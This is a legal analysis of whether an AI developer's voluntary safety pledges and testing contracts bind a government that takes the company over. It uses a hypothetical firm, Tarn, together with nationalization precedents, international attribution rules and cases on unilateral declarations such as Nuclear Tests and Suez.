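Suppose a signatory called Tarn has published a safety framework promising not to deploy any model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It has shelved one such model. Tarn also has a contract that gives an outside testing firm thirty days with every model before release. The government then takes over Tarn under a law that copies one of the statutes above, with AI in place of coal, steel, electricity or mortgages.

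| Law copied | Who holds the shelved model | Threshold promise | Published framework | Testing contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British steel, 1949 | Tarn, with the state as shareholder | Stays with Tarn | Remains Tarn's policy until the board changes it | Still binds Tarn |
| British coal, 1946 | A new public board | Stays with the old company | Does not bind the new board | Passes, unless the board rejects it as recent and unnecessary or imprudent |
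| French electricity and gas, 1946 | A new public body | Passes only if a court accepts it as an obligation | Does not bind the new body, except for any part that counts as an obligation | Passes |
| British steel, 2026, using a business transfer | A state-owned company | Arguably passes if the regulations treat the new company as Tarn | Arguably continues on the same condition | Passes if the minister includes it; the minister can also cancel it |
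| US conservatorship, 2008 | Tarn, under a conservator | Stays with Tarn | Remains Tarn's policy until the conservator changes it | Binds Tarn until the conservator repudiates it and compensates the firm |

Under the coal model, the old Tarn is still the signatory, and it keeps its promise because it no longer has any models to deploy. The new board has the shelved model and could release it immediately without breaking any promise of its own. It would not have to announce a change of approach either, because it never adopted the old one.

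The new board might own the copyright in Tarn's framework, along with the testing software and the filters built into Tarn's products, but owning a policy document does not oblige anyone to follow it. The filters would keep blocking dangerous requests until someone removed them, so the board might at first behave much as Tarn had, but only because nobody had yet decided to change anything.

The testing contract also survives in some cases where the threshold promise does not. Under the coal model, the testing firm could demand its thirty days with the shelved AI model and report that it was dangerous, but the board could still release it because the threshold promise would no longer apply.

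Tarn could have strengthened its promise by writing it into ordinary business contracts. If its agreements with hospitals and banks required it to follow its safety framework, that term would pass to the new board with the rest of each agreement. A customer could then object if the board ignored the framework. The term would be stronger if it specified the framework as it stood on a particular date, since a promise to follow the framework "as amended" would let the board change it.

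### Whether survival matters if the new owner can change the policy

Even where the pledge clearly survives a takeover, its survival may matter little, because the state may be able to drop it almost at once. After a share takeover, the state can appoint Tarn's directors, who can revise the framework. A conservator already has the directors' powers, so it can revise the framework without appointing anyone.

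The British Steel acquisition shows how quickly control of a company can change. According to Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026), a minister told the House of Commons on 16 July that the acquisition had taken place outside working hours and before the government could lay the regulations before Parliament. He said that the government would appoint a board to take forward the company's "transformation". Ministers had commercial and diplomatic reasons for the secrecy. But an AI developer could change hands in the same way, and its safety framework could change before most people knew about the takeover.

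The objection is largely right about the threshold promise, but this has little to do with nationalization. The pledge itself is weak, since a private buyer could also replace the board and rewrite the framework, and Anthropic loosened its promise to stop without any change of owner. A state takeover gives the power to revise the pledge to someone with different reasons for using it.

The objection is much weaker for contracts. A new board cannot release Tarn from its agreement with the testing firm by passing a resolution. Without the firm's consent or a special power such as the conservator's, it would have to breach the agreement and face a claim. For anyone who wants a safety promise to outlast a change of control, getting it into a contract therefore matters more than the form of the takeover.

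Whether the company survives the takeover also makes some difference to the pledge itself. If Tarn remains the signatory, it must still explain any revision. To weaken the pledge, its new directors would have to publish a statement that the company now accepts a risk it had called intolerable, and officials might hesitate to sign that.

Private shareholders could provide a further check if the state took control without buying all of them out. They might object to a release that exposed the company to lawsuits or drove away customers. In many countries, directors also owe their duties to the company rather than to the shareholder that appointed them. If the state owned all the shares, there would be no other shareholders to object.

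The pledge might also affect the price the state pays. The Lords amendments to the 2026 steel bill covered how a valuer should account for environmental and health and safety liabilities, and the minister told the Commons that compensation for British Steel could be nil. In Tarn's case, the government would have a reason to tell the valuer that the shelved model was worth little, because the company had promised never to deploy it. If the government then deployed the model, Tarn's former owners would have been paid less because of a promise the state did not keep. A compensation law could require a further payment to them if the state later used the model.

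## When a company's acts and duties count as the state's own

If Tarn remains a company after a takeover, its promise about the shelved model may still bind Tarn, but it would bind the state itself only if a rule transferred the promise to the company's new owner. A nationalization statute can contain such a rule, but the government that wrote it can usually get it changed. Duties under international law are harder to escape because a state owes them to other states and cannot cancel them alone.

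International law treats some of a company's acts as acts of the state, but it has no rule that transfers a company's promises to the state. People easily confuse the two ideas.

### What "state succession" means

The term "state succession" refers to a change in responsibility for territory, not to a state taking over a company and its promises. Under a 1978 convention in the United Nations Treaty Series, it happens when one state replaces another in the responsibility for a territory's foreign relations. The division of Czechoslovakia into two countries in 1993 was a succession of states. An American takeover of OpenAI would not be one, because no state would replace another in responsibility for any territory.

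The definition of state succession is deliberately narrow. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote in its *Draft articles on succession of States in respect of treaties with commentaries* (1974) that the definition excludes changes of government and successions between other subjects of international law, such as international organisations. A change in a company's ownership is even further from the definition than these cases.

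### The rules of attribution

A state can act only through people, so international law needs rules to decide whose conduct counts as the state's. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) is the standard statement of these rules of attribution. International courts rely on it heavily, although it is not a treaty. Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

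Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armed services, courts, agencies and local authorities. Anything an organ does in its official capacity, including commercial business, is an act of the state. A government cannot avoid this by denying organ status under its own law to a body that in fact acts as an organ. Under Article 7, an official act still counts as the state's even if the person who carried it out disobeyed orders. If an engineer at a government agency deployed Tarn's model as part of the job but against a minister's orders, the deployment would still be an act of the state.

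Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. Its policing counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not. Similarly, if a law let OpenAI decide which foreign nationals could use advanced models, those decisions might be acts of the state, while selling chatbot subscriptions would remain OpenAI's own conduct.

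Article 8 applies when someone acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct at issue. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had funded and supported the contra rebels, but the court refused to treat everything they did as American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened.

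In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed forces. The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding which rules of war applied in a criminal trial, not whether a state was responsible. Under the stricter test, an AI developer would not be acting for the state merely because it depended on the government for defence contracts and chips. A government could therefore gradually gain a great deal of control over a developer before any release became the state's act.

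Article 11 covers conduct that was not the state's when it happened but that the state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. In the leading example, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and its staff in 1979. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. The International Court of Justice held that these decisions turned the continuing occupation into acts of the Iranian state. The state has to clearly and unequivocally identify the conduct and make it its own, so ordinary approval is not enough.

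If a government took over Tarn and declared that it regarded Tarn's signing in Seoul as its own act, article 11 would not bind the state to the pledge. The article only determines whose act something was, and signing a pledge breaches nothing. The Commission also treats attribution separately from the rules on who can make commitments for a state, such as a head of government or a foreign minister. The declaration might still bind the state as a statement of its own, under the separate rules on such statements.

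### Why a state-owned company counts as separate

A company is normally a different legal person from its shareholders, even when the shareholder is a state. The usual international authority is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). The company was incorporated in Toronto and supplied electricity in Catalonia through subsidiaries. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who said Spanish measures had ruined the company. The Court rejected the claim because the injured party was the Canadian company, and an injury to a company is not automatically an injury to its shareholders' own rights.

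The Court accepted that judges may sometimes disregard a company's separate legal identity, for example to prevent fraud. The International Law Commission drew on the judgment for its presumption that a state-owned company's ordinary business is not the state's conduct. Baetens (2021) likewise writes that the home state is in principle not responsible for such a company, "unless the corporate veil is lifted".

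The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *First National City Bank v. Banco Para El Comercio Exterior de Cuba* (1983), known as *Bancec* after the Cuban bank involved. Cuba created Bancec in 1960 to handle foreign trade. The government supplied all its capital, owned all its stock and took its profits. Its president, Che Guevara, was also a government minister. Bancec asked Citibank to pay $193,280.30 for a shipment of sugar. Within days Cuba nationalized Citibank's Cuban branches, and Citibank kept the money as partial compensation. Bancec sued, and about three weeks later Cuba dissolved it and divided its assets between the central bank and state trading enterprises.

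Even on these facts, the U.S. Supreme Court began with a presumption that Bancec was separate from Cuba. It reasoned that if courts freely ignored the distinction, lenders could not know whether a state company's assets might be used to pay the government's debts. But the Court set the presumption aside because only the Cuban government stood to gain from the claim, and it would otherwise have escaped liability for the seizure. The Court warned that states could avoid international law "simply by creating juridical entities whenever the need arises".

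American courts now set the presumption aside in two situations: when the state controls the company extensively, or when treating them as separate would cause fraud or injustice. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* lists five factors that courts consider:

- how much economic control the government has
- whether it receives the profits
- how far officials manage the company
- whether the government is the real beneficiary of what the company does
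- whether separateness would give the state benefits in American courts while it avoided its obligations

In a later case, a Canadian mining company with a $1.2 billion arbitration award against Venezuela persuaded the courts to disregard the separate legal status of Venezuela's national oil company.

*Bancec* is a limited guide to AI takeovers. It concerns foreign states in American courts, so it would not govern an American takeover of OpenAI. It also made a company answer for the state's debt, whereas someone relying on Tarn's pledge would want the state to answer for the company's promise. The same reasoning could support that claim, but the claimant would still need a promise that a court could enforce, such as Tarn's contract with the testing firm. Tarn's threshold promise probably would not qualify.

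### The same release in four settings

Suppose that somebody releases Tarn's shelved model and another country complains. Whether the release is the state's act depends on who made the decision.

If a government laboratory released the model, article 4 would normally make the release the state's own act. But private contractors run some government laboratories, including Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the US government owns. If such a laboratory released the model, lawyers might have to rely on article 5 or article 8 instead, and a government order to release it would be the simplest thing to prove.

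If Tarn were wholly state-owned, its release of the model would be presumed to be the company's own act. The Commission contrasts two groups of cases from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. The tribunal did not attribute a state oil company's seizure of property to Iran when nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. It did attribute conduct to Iran when evidence showed that Iran had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. The release would therefore be the state's act if a minister told Tarn's board to release the model, but probably not if the minister appointed the board and then left it alone.

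Evidence of such instructions can be hard to get. After Argentina nationalized the oil company YPF, former shareholders who had won a large American judgment sought officials' texts and emails, hoping to show that state banks and the state airline were "alter egos" of the government, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *US backs Argentina in discovery fight in US$18-billion YPF case* (2026). The US Justice Department called the request improper. Wolters Kluwer's *Is the YPF Case a Wake-up Call for Funders and Investors?* reports that an appeals court reversed the judgment in late March 2026, which left no award to collect. The claimants had sought the same kind of messages that would show who decided to release an AI model.

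A 10% stake changes very little by itself. The size of a state's holding is not decisive under article 5, and under article 8 a minority shareholder does not control a release just by voting for it. This could be different if the stake carried special rights. If officials used a special voting right to force the release through, the state would have used its ownership to get that result.

A private company acting under a government order is a much clearer case than a state-owned company acting on its own. If the Pentagon ordered a privately owned Tarn to deploy the model, article 8 would probably make the deployment the state's act, and the order itself would be a state act either way. Informal pressure is harder to classify. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request in June 2026, the request was an act of the US government, but the delay was the government's act only if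 the request amounted to an instruction.

### Attribution without a duty

In the easiest of these cases, a government laboratory releases the model, and nobody disputes that the state did it. Canada then complains that Tarn had promised in Seoul to hold such models back. The government can answer that it never made that promise, and Canada cannot use the rules of attribution to rebut this.

Under article 12, a state breaches an international obligation when its act does not conform to what that obligation requires of it. The obligation can come from a treaty, custom, a general principle of law or the state's own unilateral act. A corporate pledge is none of these. When a state adopts someone else's conduct as its own under article 11, that conduct is still a breach only if it violates the state's own obligations.

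This limit holds even for contracts that a state organ signed itself. The International Law Commission notes that breaking such a contract is not as such a violation of international law. Something more is needed, such as the state's courts denying the other party a fair hearing. If a broken contract is not enough, it is hard to see how a company's broken voluntary pledge could be.

The state does have duties of its own. If it used Tarn's model to develop a biological weapon, it would violate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, to which nearly every state is a party. That duty would apply even if Tarn had never made its safety pledges in Seoul.

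### The pledge as evidence of due care

A better argument for the pledge relies on the duty of due diligence that states already have, meaning a duty to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms, so it does not require the pledge to transfer. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court did not need to find that Albania had laid them. A state can similarly be responsible for failing to prevent harm by private parties.

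*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because of the danger it poses to human life. It also observes that international human rights law places duties on states but does not currently place them directly on companies. If this is right, a takeover transfers a dangerous model from an owner without those duties to one with them. The state would then have to take care both in using the model itself and in supervising others.

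Reasonable care is a vague standard, and the pledge could help a court decide what it requires. Tarn's test results would show that the danger was foreseeable, and its decision to shelve the model would show that holding it back was practicable. The promises of twenty developers in six countries to set similar limits would be some evidence of what careful developers do. The Commission accepts that a country's internal rules can be relevant facts when a court applies an international standard. A court could use a company's safety framework in much the same way, although it is not a national law.

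This argument also partly gets around the revision clause. A government that took over Tarn could quickly raise the threshold, but it would still have the old test results, and a new policy document would not be enough to justify ignoring them.

Even so, the pledge would only be evidence. The government could show that it had added other safeguards, or that Tarn's threshold was unusually cautious. It could point out that the companies chose different thresholds and that some had since loosened their promises, which makes it hard to identify a common standard. A court would also have to accept that a duty of care covers the release of an AI model, and no international court has ruled on that yet. Another state would probably find it easier to bring such a claim after the model had caused harm abroad than while the government was still deciding whether to use it.

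## When a government's own statement binds it under international law

Canada's complaint about Tarn's model fails because the government that released the model never promised to hold it back. Canada might have a case if the government had made such a promise itself after the takeover. A state can bind itself under international law by a public statement, called a unilateral declaration, without signing a treaty or getting anything in return.

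Most political statements do not legally bind the government that makes them. Governments would announce fewer plans if each announcement created a legal duty. The rules for telling a binding promise from an ordinary announcement come mainly from a dispute about nuclear weapons.

### France's promise to end atmospheric tests

France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia every year but one from 1966 to 1972. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973, and Australia asked the Court to declare further tests unlawful and order France to stop. France replied that the Court had no jurisdiction and refused to take part. The Court issued an interim order telling France to avoid tests that caused fallout on Australian territory, but France tested again in 1973 and 1974.

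While the case was pending, French officials announced that the atmospheric tests would end because France could now test underground. The Court considered six statements, all from 1974.

| Date | Speaker | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Office of the President | Communiqué | France will be able to move to underground tests after the summer series |
| 10 June | French embassy in Wellington | Diplomatic note | The coming atmospheric tests will be the last "in the normal course of events" |
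| 25 July | The President | Press conference | He had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last |
| 16 August | Defence minister | Television interview | The government had done its best to make these atmospheric tests the last |
| 25 September | Foreign minister | Speech to the UN General Assembly | France has taken steps to continue its programme underground from the next year |
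| 11 October | Defence minister | Press conference | There will be no atmospheric tests in 1975 |

Australia did not think these statements amounted to a promise. Its Attorney-General told the Australian Senate in September that a plan to test underground was different from an assurance that atmospheric tests would stop, and that France still reserved the right to hold them.

In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object, because France had bound itself through public statements to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests, which was what Australia wanted. The Court therefore never decided whether the tests had been lawful.

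The International Court of Justice (1974) gave most weight to the President's words because the public statements of a head of state are acts of the state in international relations. The Court held that his statements and those of his ministers "constitute a whole", because the ministers had spoken under his authority and all the statements were consistent.

Reading France's statements together helped the Court deal with the caveat in the embassy's note. The phrase "in the normal course of events" might have left France free to resume atmospheric tests if something unusual happened. But the President later spoke without the caveat, and in October the defence minister agreed, when someone pointed it out, that he had omitted it too. The Court concluded that France's promise was not subject to the caveat.

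The Court inferred from French officials' statements, and from the circumstances in which they made them, that France meant to take on a legal duty, even though France had never said so. France had announced the end of the tests to the world during a dispute about them, and it had to assume that other governments might rely on the announcement. No other government needed to accept the promise, or even reply to it, for it to be binding. The Court based the promise's binding force on good faith, which is also why states must keep treaties.

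However, France was bound only to do what it had promised. When New Zealand returned to the Court in 1995 over French underground tests, the Court answered that France had promised only to stop testing in the atmosphere (Rodríguez Cedeño, 2005, *Eighth report on unilateral acts of States*). Similarly, a government that promised not to deploy Tarn's model would probably remain free to keep it and train it further.

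### The test in the Guiding Principles

Rodríguez Cedeño wrote his report for the International Law Commission, the UN body that also drafted the rules of attribution. A year later the Commission adopted ten principles on the subject. The principles are not a treaty, and the Commission records that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them and recommended circulating them. They are still a convenient statement of the law because they follow the Court's judgments closely.

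The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) can be turned into a test with five steps:

1. **Intention.** The state must make the declaration publicly and show that it means to be bound. The evidence is the content of the declaration, the circumstances and the reactions of other states.
2. **Authority.** A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the state by virtue of the office. Anyone else needs the state's authorization to speak for it in a particular field.
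3. **Clear and specific terms.** A vague declaration creates no obligation.
4. **Restrictive reading.** If the extent of the obligation is in doubt, the narrower interpretation prevails.
5. **No arbitrary revocation.** Whether a state may withdraw depends on what the declaration provides about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

A declaration can be oral or written, and a state can address it to one country or to everyone. It binds only the state that makes it. If the United States promised to hold back a dangerous AI model, China would not have to do the same unless it clearly accepted that obligation.

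A leader can have more authority under international law than under the country's own constitution. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister wrote to Venezuela that Colombia did not oppose its sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. Colombian judges later set the note aside because the minister lacked the power to write it, but the Colombian government never disputed that the commitment was valid under international law. An American president could therefore bind the United States by making a promise about AI at the UN, even if Congress had never approved it.

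### Statements that failed

In three later cases, the Court repeated that a state can bind itself by its own statements, but each time it found that the state had not done so.

The first concerned the border between Mali and Burkina Faso. In April 1975, while African governments were trying to mediate, Mali's head of state told the news agency France-Presse that his government would comply with the mediators' decision even if they ran the frontier through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso argued that this promise bound Mali. Mali called the remark "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences".

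A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) sided with Mali. The speaker had authority, but the judges doubted that he had meant to bind his country. They thought more caution than usual was needed because he had not addressed anyone in particular. They also noted that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement to accept the mediators' findings. France did not have that option in 1974, because a deal with Australia would have undermined its position that the tests were lawful.

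In *Armed Activities* (2006), the International Court of Justice's decision depended on the wording of a government's statement. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation, a formal exception that kept the Court from hearing disputes under the convention. In 2005 its justice minister told a UN human rights body that Rwanda would "shortly" withdraw its remaining reservations. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was suing Rwanda, argued that this statement removed the obstacle.

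Rwanda replied that a justice minister could not bind the state. The Court rejected this as a general rule, because states increasingly let ministers with technical portfolios, and even some officials, speak for them in their own fields. But it found that the minister had at most declared an intention, because she had not mentioned the Genocide Convention or given a date, and had been presenting her government's general human rights policy.

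Bolivia lost its coastline to Chile in the nineteenth century. In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), it argued before the International Court of Justice that Chile had since bound itself to negotiate about giving it access to the sea. Bolivia cited declarations by Chilean presidents, ministers and diplomats going back to 1919. Chile had said, for example, that it was willing "to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal". The Court held that being willing to negotiate is different from undertaking to do so.

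Bolivia also argued that the statements created an obligation if the Court considered them together, as it had done with France's. The International Court of Justice (2018) replied that this did not change the result. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, because the Commission's commentary on the French case accepts that a series of statements can bind a state even if none would alone. The best explanation is probably that the French statements included the President's unqualified statement that the tests would end, and the others helped to show how seriously he meant it. Chile's officials had only expressed willingness, however often they repeated it.

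The *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* draws a less sharp line between willingness and obligation. In it, Patrick Robinson discussed how an expression of willingness can become a legal obligation, and concluded that Chile did have to negotiate. However, he relied on treaty law, finding that some of the documents the two countries exchanged were treaties, so his argument would be of little use to someone who had only a government's speech.

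### Who spoke in Seoul

The original Seoul pledge does not bind any state as that state's own statement, whatever its wording or the intention behind it, because no state made it. The British and South Korean governments only announced it. Even if OpenAI's chief executive had signed it intending to create a legal duty, that intention would have been the company's.

The governments at the summit also issued their own text. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit (2024)*, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI. These leaders had authority to bind their states, and they included the leaders of the American, Canadian, French and South Korean signatory companies' home countries. But dedication to dialogue is even vaguer than Rwanda's promise about its reservations,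 and it does not commit any government to holding back a model.

The company made the May 2024 pledge, and a later takeover does not turn it into a statement by the government. To be bound by a unilateral declaration about AI thresholds, the government would have to make a new statement itself.

### Three statements after a takeover

Suppose the government has taken over Tarn and now runs it as a public laboratory. Tarn's shelved model is still on its servers. Other countries are worried, and three people try to reassure them.

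The laboratory's director first tells reporters that Tarn's safety framework "remains in force". This probably does not bind the state. Even if the director's acts count as the state's conduct, that does not empower the director to make international promises. The Court's remark about "certain officials" in the Rwandan case may allow a narrow exception. If the government had sent the director to an international meeting to explain what it would do with the model, other states could argue that it had authorized the director to speak for it.

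Even then, the director's wording would be a problem because it describes only the laboratory's present policy. The owner can still amend a framework that remains in force, so the statement does not tell a listener what the state will do next year.

The technology minister goes further and says the government "will honour" the framework. This statement comes much closer to meeting the authority requirement, because AI safety is within a technology minister's field. The argument that it binds the state would be stronger if the minister also handled AI in the country's foreign relations and spoke at an international summit. A reply to a question in the national parliament would look more like domestic policy.

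The minister's wording is better than Rwanda's in one respect, because it points to a single document that anyone can read. If that document contains a precise threshold, the promise may be specific enough. But "honour" leaves open whether the minister means the framework as it stands or as the laboratory may later revise it. Under the fourth step, that ambiguity would count in the state's favour. The minister has probably made a political promise rather than a legal one, though one could argue that the promise was legally binding if the minister named a version and a date.

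Finally, the head of government tells the UN General Assembly, "My country will not deploy any AI model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon." A head of government has the authority to bind the state without anyone's permission. The statement is addressed to the international community and specifies its own threshold, and "will not" is firmer than "is willing not to". The French President said little more than this in July 1974. Of the three statements, only this one would have a good chance of binding the state.

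The statement might still not bind the government. A court could ask, as the judges did in Mali's case, why a government that wanted to be bound did not sign a treaty. One answer is that the government, like France, may not want to concede that international law already limits what it can do with its own models. A unilateral promise would let it reassure other states without conceding this.

Promises about nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council told the Conference on Disarmament that they would not use such weapons against countries without them, in most cases with exceptions. These formal assurances about a very dangerous technology are a closer parallel to AI safety pledges than a press interview about a frontier is. States without nuclear weapons doubted that the assurances were binding, and the Commission remarked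 that the content of the statements justified their scepticism.

If the head of government's promise did bind the state, the restrictive reading could make it narrower than listeners expected. "Deploy" might mean only releasing the model to the public, in which case the army could use it internally. There could also be disputes over whether test results showed "serious help." A promise that the state "will not use, or allow anyone else to use," a model above a particular score on a named test would be much harder to narrow. The test could become obsolete, but the government could promise to replace it only with a stricter one.

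The other two statements could still help to show that the head of government meant to bind the state. If the minister and the director kept repeating the promise without qualification, a court could read all the statements together, as it did with the French ones.

### Adopting the Seoul text as it stands

A head of government might prefer to say, "We adopt the Seoul commitments as our own." The declaration would then come from someone who can speak for the state, but it would adopt a text that companies had agreed to under the label of voluntary commitments. Three features of that text would make the declaration less likely to bind the state.

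The word "voluntary" bears on whether a government intended to be bound. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it describes all the numbered commitments, including the promise not to deploy a model in the extreme case. In Bolivia's case, the Court gave weight to the minutes of a 1920 meeting, in which Bolivia's own foreign minister stated that the declarations made there created no rights or obligations, and Chile's representative did not disagree. "Voluntary" is weaker evidence that no obligation was intended, because it may mean only that nobody forced the promise. Still, a government that wanted to avoid an obligation could cite the word to argue that it had adopted only a voluntary code.

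The words "as appropriate" affect the third and fourth steps, because a court that read the qualified duties restrictively could hold the state to little. The promise in paragraph IV to hold back a model has no such qualifier, but it depends on thresholds that the organisation sets. A state that had taken the organisation's place without naming any threshold could argue that it was free to choose one.

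The revision clause is the most damaging of the three. The Seoul text allows changes, whereas France could not rely on an arbitrary power to reconsider because nothing in its statements gave it one. Under the fifth step, one factor is what the declaration itself says about revocation, so a state that changed its approach and explained why would have a good defence against the charge of acting arbitrarily. On the wide reading of the clause, this defence would cover even the promise to hold back dangerous models.

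The French case also suggests a remedy, because the embassy's caveat stopped mattering once the President and the defence minister had spoken without it. A government that adopted the Seoul text could later restate paragraph IV in its own words, leave out "voluntary", name the thresholds and say that the revision clause does not apply to those thresholds. Other governments could ask it to do this, and if it refused to drop the qualifiers, they would have reason to think that it did not want to be bound.

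### Taking a promise back

In 1957, discussing the promise Egypt made after nationalizing the Suez Canal Company, France's representative told the UN Security Council that a state could amend or annul a unilateral declaration in the same way it had made it. In 1974, the Court refused to interpret France's own promise about nuclear tests as leaving France free to do this.

If the head of government's promise at the UN was binding, an election would not end it, because a new government represents the same state. The pledge Tarn made as a company is different, because Tarn's new directors could rewrite the company's framework at their first meeting.

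A later government that wanted to deploy the shelved model would have to justify doing so under the Commission's three considerations. The speech contained no terms on revocation that the government could invoke. Reliance would depend on what other countries had done. If Japan had dropped a plan to restrict Tarn's products because of the promise, Japan could argue that withdrawing the promise would harm it. Reliance would count for less if other countries had only applauded the speech.

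The government would therefore probably argue that circumstances had changed, for instance because a rival state had deployed a comparable model. The Commission allows this argument only within the strict limits that apply to treaties. Broadly, the change must be unforeseen, affect an essential basis of the promise, and radically transform what the state still has to do. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the Court rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty on this ground, partly because advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseeable. Progress by a rival AI developer would be even easier to foresee, so a government that wanted an exception for it would do better to state it in the original promise.

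### Whether public intention is enough

All of this assumes that a state can bind itself just by speaking publicly and intending to be bound. Alfred Rubin, an American international lawyer, questioned that assumption in 1977. Rodríguez Cedeño quotes a passage in which Rubin examined Egypt's promise about the canal and found "no consensus supporting a rule" of that kind. Rubin thought something more was needed, such as negotiations, a favourable reaction from other states, a tribunal that officially received the declaration, or an earlier obligation that supported it.

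In his 1997 book on the sources of international law, V. D. Degan drew the opposite lesson from the same promise. He thought Egypt had shown that a state may find it useful to take on far-reaching obligations alone rather than negotiate them with others. He saw no reason in principle to doubt such obligations merely because they were not in a treaty.

Rubin and Degan were partly answering different questions. Rubin asked whether states had in fact accepted such a rule, while Degan asked whether a state could bind itself in this way at all. The Court and the Commission clearly support Degan on his question. The Court stated in 1974 that a public undertaking made with intent to be bound is binding without any reply from other states, and neither body has since withdrawn it.

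The results of the cases support Rubin's view more. The Court held that the statements by Mali, Rwanda and Chile were not binding. It held that France's was, but France made it during a lawsuit, after Australia had repeatedly asked for exactly that assurance. Although the Court did not treat these facts as necessary, they resemble the additional factors that Rubin wanted. Even some judges in the majority had reservations. Judge Gros voted for the outcome but wrote, in a separate opinion published with the *Declaration of Judge Lachs* (1974), that his view did not rest on the Court's reasoning.

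The Commission acknowledged that in practice it is often hard to tell whether a state's statement has legal effects because of the intention it expressed or because of the expectations it raised in others. This distinction could decide the case of Tarn's model. If intention alone is enough, the speech to the General Assembly may bind the state from the moment the head of government makes it. If Rubin was right, it would matter whether anyone had asked for the promise or responded to it. Canada could remove much of the doubt by asking the government in writing beforehand for an assurance about the shelved model, and by replying publicly afterwards that it was relying on the answer.

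## Egypt's promise after it nationalized the Suez Canal Company

The promise that Rubin and Degan disagreed about is the closest precedent for a government taking over an AI developer and adopting its safety pledges. In July 1956, Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Nine months later, it told other countries in writing how it would run the canal.

### What the nationalization law transferred

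The Universal Company of the Suez Maritime Canal, an Egyptian company with mostly French and British shareholders, ran the canal under a concession from the Egyptian government. President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalized it by Law 285 on 26 July 1956. Article I of the law transferred all the company's "assets, rights and obligations" to "the Nation" (*Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal*, 1956). Article II created the Suez Canal Authority, a public body with its own budget, to run the canal.

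The law also ordered the company's staff to stay in their jobs, and anyone who left without permission faced prison and the loss of their pension. But according to the Soviet delegate at the UN Security Council's *777th Meeting* (1957), the old company had withdrawn all its pilots, so Egypt had to train and hire new ones.

Although Article I seems to settle what happened to the company's obligations, the company had made some of its most important promises to the Egyptian government. In 1936, for example, the two agreed on the tolls ships would pay. After the nationalization, Egypt was on both sides of that agreement and could presumably release itself. Shipowners who had relied on the agreement needed a new promise from Egypt to them or to their governments.

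### The pressure on Egypt

Britain, France and the United States protested that the nationalization was illegal. In August 1956, eighteen of the twenty-two states meeting in London proposed an international board for the canal, but Nasser rejected the proposal. On 13 October the Security Council unanimously adopted six requirements for any settlement, including free transit without discrimination, tolls agreed between Egypt and the canal's users, and the insulation of the canal's operation "from the politics of any country". Egypt accepted all six. Within weeks Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt. Sunken ships blocked the canal until a UN team cleared it the following spring.

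In March 1957 Egypt circulated a draft declaration setting out its promise, and the United States replied with a much stronger draft. Three of the changes in the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt* would have limited Egypt's freedom most. They would have allowed states that used the canal to formally join the declaration, prevented Egypt from altering it without their agreement, and given the users' representatives a right of access to check how Egypt was treating complaints. The final text includes none of these changes.

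### What Egypt promised

Egypt's foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi, sent the final declaration to the UN on 24 April 1957, as the canal reopened to normal traffic. The table summarises the main promises in Fawzi's *Déclaration sur le canal de Suez* (1957).

| Subject | Egypt's promise | What a user could do about a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Free and uninterrupted passage for all nations, within the limits of the Constantinople Convention of 1888 | States that were parties to the Convention could go to the International Court of Justice |
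| Tolls | Keep to the 1936 agreement; no rise above 1% in any twelve months without negotiation | Go to arbitration if negotiations failed |
| Upkeep | Modernize the canal, carry out the old company's eighth and ninth improvement programmes, and put 25% of gross receipts into a development fund | Rely on a general promise to settle disputes under the UN Charter |
| Canal Code, the rules for using the canal | Give notice of any change | Go to arbitration if the change affected a promise in the declaration |
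| Equal treatment | Give no ship or company an advantage that others could not have on the same conditions | Complain to the Authority, then go to arbitration |

The Constantinople Convention is a treaty between European powers and the Ottoman Empire, which then included Egypt. It opened the canal to ships of every country in war and peace. Egypt considered itself bound by the treaty and reaffirmed it in the first paragraph of the declaration.

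For complaints about equal treatment or the Code, the user and the Authority would each choose one arbitrator and agree on a third. If they could not agree, the President of the International Court of Justice would choose the third. The arbitrators' majority decisions would bind both sides. Egypt may have promised more than it inherited from the old company. Its delegate told the Security Council that users had had no such procedure under the company, and that the company had set aside a smaller share of its receipts for development.

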